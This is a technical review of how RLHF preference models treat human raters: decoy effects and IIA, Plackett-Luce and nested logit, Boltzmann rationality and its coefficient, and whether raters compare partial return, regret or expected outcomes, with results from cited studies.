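Huber, Payne and Puto published the experimental design behind the attraction effect, or decoy effect, in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a design in which one group chooses between two comparable products, a target and a competitor, while another group also sees a decoy that is worse in every respect than the target but not than the competitor. Frederick, Lee and Baskin applied the design to gambles in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014). People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, raised the share who chose the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. In a second study with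 different amounts, a decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37%.

These increases are a deeper problem for choice models than the pet example. If each person picks the option with the highest reward, and those rewards don't depend on the menu, adding an option can't make any existing option more popular. This is true however noisy the rewards are and however much people differ.

However, the attraction effect may depend heavily on how researchers present the options. When Frederick and colleagues showed the chances of winning as the shaded part of a wheel instead of a number, the decoy barely changed the target's share, which went from 24% to 26% in one study and from 34% to 35% in the other. They also ran 19 studies with more realistic choices, such as films, drinks to taste and photographs of hotel rooms. None showed an attraction effect, and some decoys seemed to lower the target's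 share. For example, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid lowered the share choosing regular grape from 53% to 39%, although this result was just short of statistical significance.

*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites two other papers that question how widely the attraction effect applies. Castillo, however, lists reports of it in choices about job candidates, medication and political issues, and in bees and frogs. Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor who helped develop the research, said in an article for Stanford's business school that the effect still applies, with some caveats (Lee, 2014).

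Frederick and colleagues reproduced an older attraction effect using products described by both numbers and words, but the effect disappeared when they left only the words. Raters usually read answers in full instead of comparing tables of scores, so their choices may be less affected by decoys than the classic experiments suggest. A rating form that asks for separate scores on accuracy, style and safety before the final choice could recreate something like the numerical setting. However, people who estimated the wheel's probabilities as numbers before choosing still showed no attraction effect.

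### Tests on text

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of near-copies, with 1.8 million visitor votes from Arena. Arena voters never choose among three options, so their votes cannot test IIA directly, but they can test whether odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the misspelled recipe is typical, votes between near-copies should be more lopsided than the overall scores imply, and they were. Compared with votes between unrelated models, votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a reward gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one model generation and 12% for other models from the same company. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

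This matters for reward models because training pairs often contain two answers from the same language model. However, Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry implies, but they did not find the effect in the training portion of the data alone.

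In a test of longer menus, four language models judged answers to 200 prompts. Each judge saw an answer S and an outsider T, together with either a near-relative of S or an unrelated answer of similar strength. Under IIA, the odds of choosing T over S should be the same in both cases. The log-odds were 0.10 higher on average with the near-relative than with the unrelated answer (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This is a small effect compared with adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat", which would raise the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by ln 2, or about 0.69, if "cat" and "feline" split the choices evenly. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the average difference to 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear shift. Much of the effect may therefore come from related models doing well or badly on the same prompts.

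The best human evidence on longer menus is more limited. In the PRISM data set, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings, treating the highest-rated answer as the choice. Adding a closely related model clearly shifted the odds for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the log-odds rose by 0.40. For model versions in general, the estimated shift was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, and for models of different sizes it was close to zero.

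AI judges also change their order of preference when the third answer changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models judge answers A and B alongside either C or D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% to 17.0% of samples, depending on the judge and on whether the third answer came first or last. Random errors could explain some of these reversals. A judge that satisfies IIA and prefers A to B with probability 90%, whatever the third answer is, would reverse itself 18% of the time.

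In other experiments, models choose between structured options rather than answers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) finds an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates, though not for every job. It also finds strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker signs in GPT-3.5. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios. IIA held up worst of the six axioms tested, while transitivity held almost perfectly. If human raters are similar, menu effects deserve more attention than preference cycles, but neither experiment involved human raters.

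### Learning from rankings

When a rater ranks several answers, the usual model is Plackett-Luce, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-answer case, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best answer on the menu, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

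*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how DPO extends to this model. The constant Z cancels at every stage, as it does for pairs. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses only the first factor, which compares one good answer with several bad ones. Developers can also split a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

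Every factor in the Plackett-Luce formula assumes IIA, so the format can change the learned reward. The table shows five formats applied to the 60-40 population from Xu and colleagues. The longer menus contain two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer, and raters order answers of the same type at random.

| What raters do and how developers fit it | Reward of type 1 minus type 2 | Predicted share preferring type 1 |
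|---|---|---|
| Compare one answer of each type | 0.41 | 60% |
| Pick the best of three, fitted as one choice | −0.29 | 43% |
| Pick the best of three, split into pairs | −0.29 | 43% |
| Rank all three, split into pairs | 0.41 | 60% |
| Rank all three, fitted with Plackett-Luce | 0.69 | 67% |

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting choices from longer menus into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. In this example, splitting works only if raters rank every answer. If they mark only a favorite, the type 2 answer beats a given type 1 answer on 40% of menus and loses to it on 30%. On the remaining 30%, the other type 1 answer wins, so the data don't show which of the first two the rater prefers. With full rankings, Plackett-Luce instead overstates the preference for type 1. People who rank one type 1 answer first always rank the other second, and the model treats this second choice as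 new evidence for type 1, although it reflects the same taste. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a method, RCPO, that allows other ranking models, including Mallows models, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from a central one.

### Nested and mixed logit

Nested logit is one of two standard ways economists relax IIA while keeping most of the logistic formula. It groups similar options into nests and gives each nest a number τ, between 0 and 1, for how dissimilar its members are. Suppose raters choose among "cat", "feline" and "dog", which have equal rewards, and "cat" and "feline" share a nest. The share choosing "dog" is then 1/(1 + 2^τ), which rises from a third at τ = 1, as in the standard formula, to a half as τ approaches 0. If raters choose between only two answers, A and B, from the same nest, the probability of choosing A is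 σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ). A low τ therefore also makes raters more likely to choose the higher-reward answer when the two are near-copies, for the same difference in reward.

When the AI judges chose among three answers, Bakshi and colleagues' estimates of τ were mostly between 0.8 and 0.95. In the pet example, those values would give "dog" only a 34% to 36% chance of being chosen. But two models from the same family differ far more than "cat" and "feline" do, so τ could be much lower for paraphrases of a single answer. For three of the four judges, the nested logit with τ estimated from pairs predicted choices among three answers worse than plain IIA did.

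A mixed logit instead averages the standard formula over different types of rater, each with their own rewards. In the pet example, it can get arbitrarily close to the correct split of one half, one quarter and one quarter if half the raters strongly prefer "dog" and half strongly prefer the other two words. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits the equivalent model for rankings, a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. Fitting this mixture directly would require running every response through every model in it at each training step, so MoPLEx runs only a few responses in full and estimates the rest.

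Both approaches need data that show which answers appeal to the same people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a related model in which rewards have correlated normal errors. They prove that no number of pairwise choices can reveal all of the correlations, but that choices of the best of three answers can. For example, if every answer is equally good on average, raters split 50-50 on every pair whatever the correlations. Although the standard loss can go wrong on menus of three or more, developers need such menus to learn which answers are near-substitutes.

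In tests on real data about sushi, jokes and films, the correlated model trained on choices from three options usually predicted people's preferences about as well as the standard logit, and at best one or two percentage points better. It was more useful for choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi for a whole population. The logit led to a menu of two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model led to one of tuna and sea urchin, which gave more people one of their favorites.

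None of these models can reproduce the attraction effect, because they all assume that a rater's rewards stay the same when the menu changes.

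## Boltzmann rationality, or errors that shrink as the stakes grow

The Bradley-Terry formula has no setting for how careful raters are. Boltzmann rationality adds one, the rationality coefficient b. It assumes that a person picks option A from a menu with probability

P(A) = e^(b × r(A)) / (the sum of e^(b × r) over every option on the menu).

At b = 0, every option is equally likely. As b grows, the person picks the best option more and more reliably, and a negative b describes someone who tends to pick the worse options. With only two options, dividing the top and bottom by e^(b × r(A)) gives

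P(A over B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B))),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward gap multiplied by b. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of particles in a gas has the same shape, with b in place of one over the temperature.

In this model, the chance of an error depends only on b and the gap between the two answers' rewards. With b = 1, raters pick the worse answer 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. The "stakes" are therefore how much better one answer is than the other, not what the rater stands to gain. A rater who earns the same for every comparison has no financial reason to take more care when the gap is large.

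### From Luce's rule to reward-rational choice

With b = 1, the Boltzmann formula is Luce's rule with each option's strength equal to the exponential of its reward. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought noisy choice into game theory with quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, players are more likely to choose better moves but don't always choose the best one, and each takes the others' errors into account. The most common version uses the same exponential formula, with a coefficient equivalent to b.

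AI researchers also reached the formula through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, to learn what the drivers look for in a route. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes match the drivers' average counts. The researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching those averages. Under that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is a weighted sum of its counts.

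On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Other ways of learning a reward from the same data matched 75% to 78%, so most of the improvement came from learning a reward rather than from the method used to learn it. The formula has no separate b because the fitted weights absorb it.

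Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other kinds of feedback. In their method, the designer must specify which options the person had and what robot behavior each option stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned path. The robot can then infer that the planned path probably had the lower reward. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Comparisons are the easiest case because the rater sees both options. For other feedback, the designer has to guess the options, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward.

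Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and a larger shortfall means a lower b. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats this justification and notes that the model has critics. The justification concerns what to assume when nothing else is known about a person, so it is not evidence that people choose this way.

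The argument also does little to support using one b for every preference pair. With two options, the average shortfall already determines the probability of choosing each, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. If raters lose 0.1 of reward on average on every pair, they choose correctly 90% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 2. A Boltzmann model that fits the first pair has b = 2.2 and predicts 98.8% for the second. The argument gives a single b only if the shortfall is averaged over all pairs together.

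### Lapses that ignore the stakes

Some errors have nothing to do with the reward gap. A rater can misread the instructions or click the wrong button even when one answer is far better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that raters respond at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that the chance of a human error does not fall to zero however large the gap becomes. For a gap of d, the probability of choosing the better clip is then

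0.05 + 0.9 × σ(d),

which never exceeds 95%, because half of the random responses are correct by luck.

This change matters most for labels that contradict a large gap. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead of B by 6 and a rater picks B. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. With the 10% lapse rate, the magnitude is only 0.04, because a careless click is now a much more likely explanation than a mistake in the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues list the lapse rate among several changes that helped in early experiments, but they assumed the 10% rather than estimating it from their raters.

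*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of error on simulated robot tasks. One simulated rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however much the clips differed. Another followed the Boltzmann formula with b = 1. The two learning methods tested did fairly well with error-free labels but often did poorly with either of these raters. Both methods used a Bradley-Terry loss, which describes the Boltzmann rater exactly, so having the right model of the rater did not prevent the poor results. This is presumably because noisy labels carry less information, even when the loss accounts for the noise correctly.

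### Hard comparisons and similar options

Errors also depend on how hard the comparison is. Suppose a rater without training in physics compares two long derivations, one correct and one with a fatal mistake on the third line. The gap in quality is huge, but the rater may do no better than chance. In the earlier example of the misspelled recipe, the gap was tiny, but 95% of raters chose correctly. Boltzmann rationality with a single b cannot describe both cases, because it predicts fewer errors when the gap is larger.

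The recipes are easy to compare partly because they are nearly identical. Such similarity also causes a problem for the Boltzmann formula, which, like Luce's rule, gives near-copies too much probability in total. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a replacement model, LESS, which divides the exponential of each option's reward by a measure of how many options on the menu resemble it. Three almost identical options then get about as much probability in total as one of them would get alone.

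To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. A second group saw two additional routes on the right, as short as the original one. The Boltzmann formula predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. This comparison included only 37 people, which was enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that LESS is accurate. People also slightly favored one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

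The evidence on learning rewards is more mixed. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. A computer cannot list every path the arm could take, so researchers compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and the reward they infer can depend on the sample. In the laptop task, with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled paths, the inferred rewards varied less between samples with LESS than with the Boltzmann model. When the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, the rewards varied more with LESS.

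LESS does not change the predicted choice probabilities in pairwise comparisons, because answer A resembles B exactly as much as B resembles A, so the two corrections cancel and leave the Bradley-Terry formula. It could improve learning from demonstrations or long menus, but it cannot explain why raters reject the misspelled recipe so easily. The nested logit can, because it predicts more decisive choices between similar options.

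### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann rationality assumes that errors are independent, so collecting more labels should average them out. But people also have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who wants the shortest route to work but has taken a longer one four days in a row. Given that goal, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats the earlier choices as four unrelated mistakes.

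Their alternative applies the exponential formula to policies, or whole ways of behaving, instead of single decisions. A person chooses a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of b times its average reward, and then sticks to it. Seeing someone take the longer route for four days is therefore strong evidence about which route they will take on the fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well both models predicted a player's next action in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Boltzmann rationality was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people's games, even though it had learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

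This is strong evidence against independent errors in Overcooked, but the game is a long series of linked actions, while a rater usually makes one isolated choice. Laidlaw and Dragan also assumed that the reward was known and left learning a reward to future work. But they point out that a model that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the right reward when it is unknown.

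Suppose 80% of raters check the facts on a certain kind of question and pick the accurate answer, while the other 20% always pick the longer, inaccurate one. If developers pool the labels, the votes on each pair look like those of Boltzmann raters who each make a mistake 20% of the time. The difference appears only when developers record who gave each label. A rater who has picked the inaccurate answer five times will do so again, although the chance is still 20% under the Boltzmann model. If instead 80% of raters always picked the inaccurate answer, extra labels would only make the reward model more confident in it.

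Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to using one fixed formula for everyone. They argue that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic, since experts and novices can judge different things, a doctor may be more cautious than a casual user, and any rater can learn or get tired. They also criticize B-Pref because its simulated errors come from neither human data nor the literature on cognitive biases. Their paper calls for research and poses 18 open questions, but it contains no experiments and proposes no replacement formula. They concede that researchers use simple models mainly to make learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make learning harder.

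### Why choices alone cannot reveal b

A modest response to this criticism is to keep the formula but let b vary between raters or contexts. However, b appears in the formula only when multiplied by a reward, so doubling b and halving every reward leaves every probability the same, as does reversing the sign of both. No number of choices can determine both b and the rewards, so developers have to fix one of them. The usual loss sets b to 1, so any difference in b becomes part of the learned reward.

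In a simulation the true rewards are known, so researchers can set b directly. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for example, tuned b until about 95% of simulated responses agreed with the reward. The agreement rate depends on the pairs as well as the rater, because the same b produces less agreement when the rewards within each pair are closer together.

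If b is the same for every comparison, not knowing it does little harm. The learned reward is then b times the true reward, and a developer can correct for the difference in scale by retuning β. Christiano and colleagues instead removed the difference by rescaling the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation.

Fixing b does harm when raters' actual b varies between questions. Suppose the better answer leads by a true gap of 1 on both cooking and tax questions. Raters choose correctly 98% of the time on cooking, where b = 4, but only 62% of the time on tax, where b = 0.5. A reward model with b fixed at 1 learns a gap of 4 for cooking and 0.5 for tax. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the trained model favors the better cooking answer by 55 to 1 and the better tax answer by 1.6 to 1. Lowering β to 0.125 raises the odds on tax to 55 to 1, but also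 raises those on cooking to about 79 trillion to 1.

The same distortion can occur between different qualities of a single answer. If raters notice poor layout easily but often miss factual errors, the learned reward will overvalue layout relative to accuracy. This error can't be detected from the votes alone, because raters with the same b for every quality would produce identical votes if layout really did matter much more.

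Comparing b between raters is easier than comparing it between topics. If two raters share the same values and judge the same pairs, the true gaps are the same for both, so the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their b's. Cooking and tax questions have no pairs in common, so this method cannot compare b across them without outside information about the rewards.

### Estimating b by rater or by context

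Jeon and colleagues' formula already allows a separate b for each piece of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe earlier methods that vary b by the type of feedback, by the rater's expertise or reliability, or by the difficulty of the comparison, which some researchers estimate from signals such as the time a rater spends. Each label then has its own coefficient b_i, and its loss is

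−ln σ(b_i × (r(w) − r(l))),

where w is the winner and l the loser.

When the learned gap is near zero, each label moves it by an amount proportional to the label's b. One label from a rater with b = 3 therefore outweighs two opposing labels from raters with b = 0.5, so a b that varies by rater can change which answer scores higher. If b depends only on the question, it scales the effect of every label on a pair equally. For a pair taken alone, this changes the size of the fitted gap but leaves the majority's choice ahead.

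Horter and colleagues make b depend on which answer the rater chose. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The method then sets

b = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of two data sets, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a b of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

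Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases, 205 from a data set called BRU and about 29,000 from one called CogBias. They turned each question into a preference pair with one correct answer and one biased answer. The labels were simulated, with the biased answer marked as the winner three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral 7B.

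| Training | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Fixed or random b | about 2% | 9% to 10% |
| b set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The fixed values of b ranged from 0.1 to 1, and all of them failed for the same reason. With three biased labels for every correct one, the best-fitting gap is ln 3 divided by b in favor of the biased answer, so changing b changes the size of the gap but not which answer is ahead. If the correct label has a b of 0.95 and the biased labels have 0.05, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.5. At this three-to-one ratio, the correct answer comes out ahead when its b is more than three times that of the biased answer. When Horter and colleagues let b depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed b.

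In practice, this method weights each label by a judge's opinion of it, and b no longer measures how consistent a rater is. In the Boltzmann model, a low b means the rater chose almost at random, but these simulated raters chose the wrong answer 75% of the time, which would require a negative b. The method also doesn't define a proper choice model. At a gap of 1, with a b of 0.95 for choosing A and 0.05 for choosing B, the formula gives A a 72% chance and B a 49% chance, which add up to more than 100%.

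The results therefore depend on how accurate the judge is. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-b version for all 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also relied on some known answers. They used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and they chose k and θ by accuracy on a separate set of questions.

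The method still worked on CogBias when the simulation favored the biased answer five to one, and the model answered 53.5% of questions correctly. The improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant because BRU has only 21 test questions. Training did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model overrule what people say they prefer, but they argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. That defense is most convincing for questions like the one about the bank teller, which has a provably correct answer. Many of raters' comparisons have no such answer, which makes it much harder to tell whether the judge's answer corrects a bias or merely differs from the rater's.

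## What raters are taken to be comparing

The noise curve and b describe how reliably raters choose the better option, but a choice model must also specify what raters are comparing. When raters read two complete answers to one question, the usual assumption is that they compare the answers' rewards. When they see only part of something longer, such as a two-second clip of a robot or one reply in a long conversation, they could be adding up the good and bad things in that part, judging whether each step was wise, or predicting how the whole thing will end.

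### Three candidates

Most of this research concerns robots and games, where raters compare short clips of behavior. At each step of a clip, the robot or player is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. The simplest candidate is the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare partial returns, and so does most later work, according to *SP3O* (2026).

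Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far the behavior fell short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the total future reward that the best possible behavior would earn from state s. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and each mistake adds the amount of reward it costs.

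The third candidate is the outcome the rater expects. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call it the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end),

where V is the rater's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. In each model, the quantity takes the place of the reward in the logistic formula, with a minus sign for regret because less is better.

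Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for every move and earns 50 when it reaches its destination, which is six moves away. In clip A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction but picks up a coin worth 1 on each of the first two. In clip B, it drives three moves toward the destination. With b = 1, the models predict very different choices:

| Quantity compared | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted share choosing A |
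|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Regret | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Expected outcome, correct beliefs | 40 | 44 | 2% |
| Expected outcome, false belief | 47 | 44 | 95% |

The false belief in the last row comes from an example by Marklund and Van Roy. The rater thinks a vehicle leaving one edge of the map reappears at the opposite edge, so clip A seems to end only two moves from the destination.

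In another example from Knox and colleagues, a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall has a higher partial return than a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape, provided the first clip ends before the impact.

When outcomes are random, regret uses the average result of each action instead of the actual one. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return but still adds regret, because the ticket was a poor bet. A variant called the change in expected return, partial return + V*(end) − V*(start), includes the winnings.

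### Which candidate fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. After practicing the game, they judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

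The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Participants could call two clips equal, and even a perfect model of this kind has a loss of 0.69 on those answers.

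A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip. However, the game involved no chance, so regret and the change in expected return were identical, and the results cannot distinguish whether people judged decisions or expected outcomes. Participants were also instructed to maximize the van's earnings, which may have encouraged them to think ahead.

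*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a smaller study in which five volunteers compared clips and could see each clip's total reward. In some comparisons, most chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring behavior could look clumsy or indirect.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from their participants' choices. With small samples, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With large samples, both models did well, but the partial return model did so only because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices to help it. Without that batch, it produced worse driving than random moves.

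### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When raters choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as a reward. In clip A, the three moves have rewards of 0, 0 and −1 but advantages of −1, −1 and −2. In clip B, every move has a reward of −1 and an advantage of 0.

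Maximizing the sum of advantages leads to the same best behavior as maximizing the sum of rewards, and it makes learning faster because each move's score already reflects its consequences. The best behavior is guaranteed to stay the same if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, but choices between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every score. Such a constant is harmless when scoring single answers to a prompt. In the driving game it can change the best behavior, because it is added at every move and so affects longer drives more. On plain road, driving in circles loses an average of 1 per move. If every learned score is more than 1 too high, the van can earn an unlimited total by circling and never arriving. If the scores are far too low, hitting a nearby sheep can score higher than a long drive to the destination, because it ends the game sooner.

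In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned scores as rewards with picking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether driving in circles earned a positive total and whether the best behavior was to finish the task. Adding clips that continue after the game ends, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not fully solve the problem.

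The same missing constant can cause an algorithm to learn the wrong behavior even when raters do compare partial returns. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that, given unlimited choices, an algorithm can always identify the best behavior if the choices are based on regret, but not always if they are based on partial return.

For chatbots, the follow-up paper suggests a new interpretation of existing methods that leaves the code unchanged. Developers usually train each reply as if the conversation ended there, which is hard to justify if the score measures only the reply's immediate value. A clarifying question, for example, gives the user nothing right away but may lead to a much better answer. If raters judge a reply by where it leaves the conversation, the score already accounts for what comes later, and choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense. *A Regret Minimization Framework on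 Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators may favor a piece of unfinished reasoning because they expect it to end well. However, the evidence from Knox and colleagues comes from a driving game, and people may judge text differently.

### Training raters to fit the model

Developers could change how raters choose instead of changing the model to fit raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the first experiment, they showed participants each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. This was a proof of concept, since calculating those numbers requires the true reward, which developers don't have.

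In the second experiment, participants were taught to calculate one of the two quantities and base a choice on it, and they practiced with feedback. In another version, they were taught the method in the delivery game and then tested in a spaceship game that had different rewards.

The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). A final version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, and used the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return.

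| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Shift toward target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Teach the quantity | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Teach it in another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
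| | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant | Better |
| Reword it, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

Teaching had a much clearer effect than rewording. Regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship game, perhaps because it was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble focusing than those who learned partial return. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement. With the random tunnels, the question about where to start significantly shifted choices toward regret, although regret was not its target. Most groups had only about ten people, so the results for individual wordings are tentative.

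Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. In the van example, a rater trained to compare partial returns should choose clip A, even if they still want the van to reach its destination. That choice is terrible advice on how to drive, but an algorithm that assumes partial return can correctly infer from many such choices that each move subtracts 1 from the return and each coin adds 1, and can learn the value of arriving from other clips.

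The experiments could test this claim because every participant had been taught the same dollar values, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against them. This is also the experiments' main limitation, since participants were applying values that someone else had given them. When people rate chatbot answers, there are no known values to check against. The raters' instructions may also cover what to value as well as how to compare answers, for example by telling them to put accuracy ahead of friendliness. If their choices then fit the model better, that may only be because they adopted the developer's priorities.

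A closer fit between people's choices and the preference model does not guarantee a better learned reward either. Teaching people the partial return model clearly shifted their choices toward it, but the reward learned from those choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the partial return model cannot fully determine the reward.

### False beliefs about what comes next

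Raters who judge by expected outcomes can share the same goal but disagree about which clip is better. Under the regret model, an algorithm given the real map would wrongly infer that the rater who thinks the map wraps around highly values the left edge itself, when that rater sees it as a shortcut.

A model that uses the bootstrapped return avoids this error by learning the reward r and the rater's forecast V separately. They can be separated because r applies to every step in a clip, while V applies only to the final state. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, so the choice between them depends only on r.

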